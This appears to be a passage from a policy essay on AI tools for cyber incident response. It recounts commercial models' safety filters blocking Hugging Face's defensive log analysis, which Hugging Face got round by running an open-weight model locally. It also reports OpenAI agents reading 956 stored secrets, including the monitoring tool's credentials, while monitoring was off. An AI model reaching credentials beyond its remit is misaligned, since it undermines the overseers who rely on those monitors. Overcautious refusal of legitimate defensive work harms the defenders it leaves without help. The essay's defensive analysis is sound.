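An older tool can still help if the task has a fixed standard and people can check the result. Hugging Face had to reconstruct what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. It then ran GLM-5.2, a less advanced open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

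Hugging Face concluded that defenders should vet a capable model before an incident and be able to run it themselves. This is good advice for agencies too, but they would probably struggle to get approval for the model Hugging Face used, GLM-5.2, because it comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai. A crisis team that relies on a commercial chatbot could test it now with records of an old attack. If the filters block the work, the team can ask the vendor for an exception before an emergency.

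Older tools help defenders least when attackers have newer ones and can find flaws first. Defenders would then do better to disconnect the most exposed systems, which they can do without knowing where the flaws are.

If attackers take control of a hospital's systems in 13 hours and officials hear about it three days later, a new crisis tool that merges reports can help with the recovery but cannot prevent the break-in. Only defenses that already run on the hospital's systems, with permission to act at night and on weekends, could respond in time. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but it was not running this monitoring on the tests.

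A tool also helps little when officials already know what to do but lack the staff or authority to do it. After the PHP fixes came out, agencies needed people, rather than more analysis, to find the affected servers and install the new version.

Attackers may also gain access to a crisis team's AI tool. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets from the company's own systems, including credentials for the cybersecurity monitoring tool that had raised the alert that day. If attackers held such credentials for the crisis team's tool, the team would have to merge the hospital reports by hand until someone had checked the tool.
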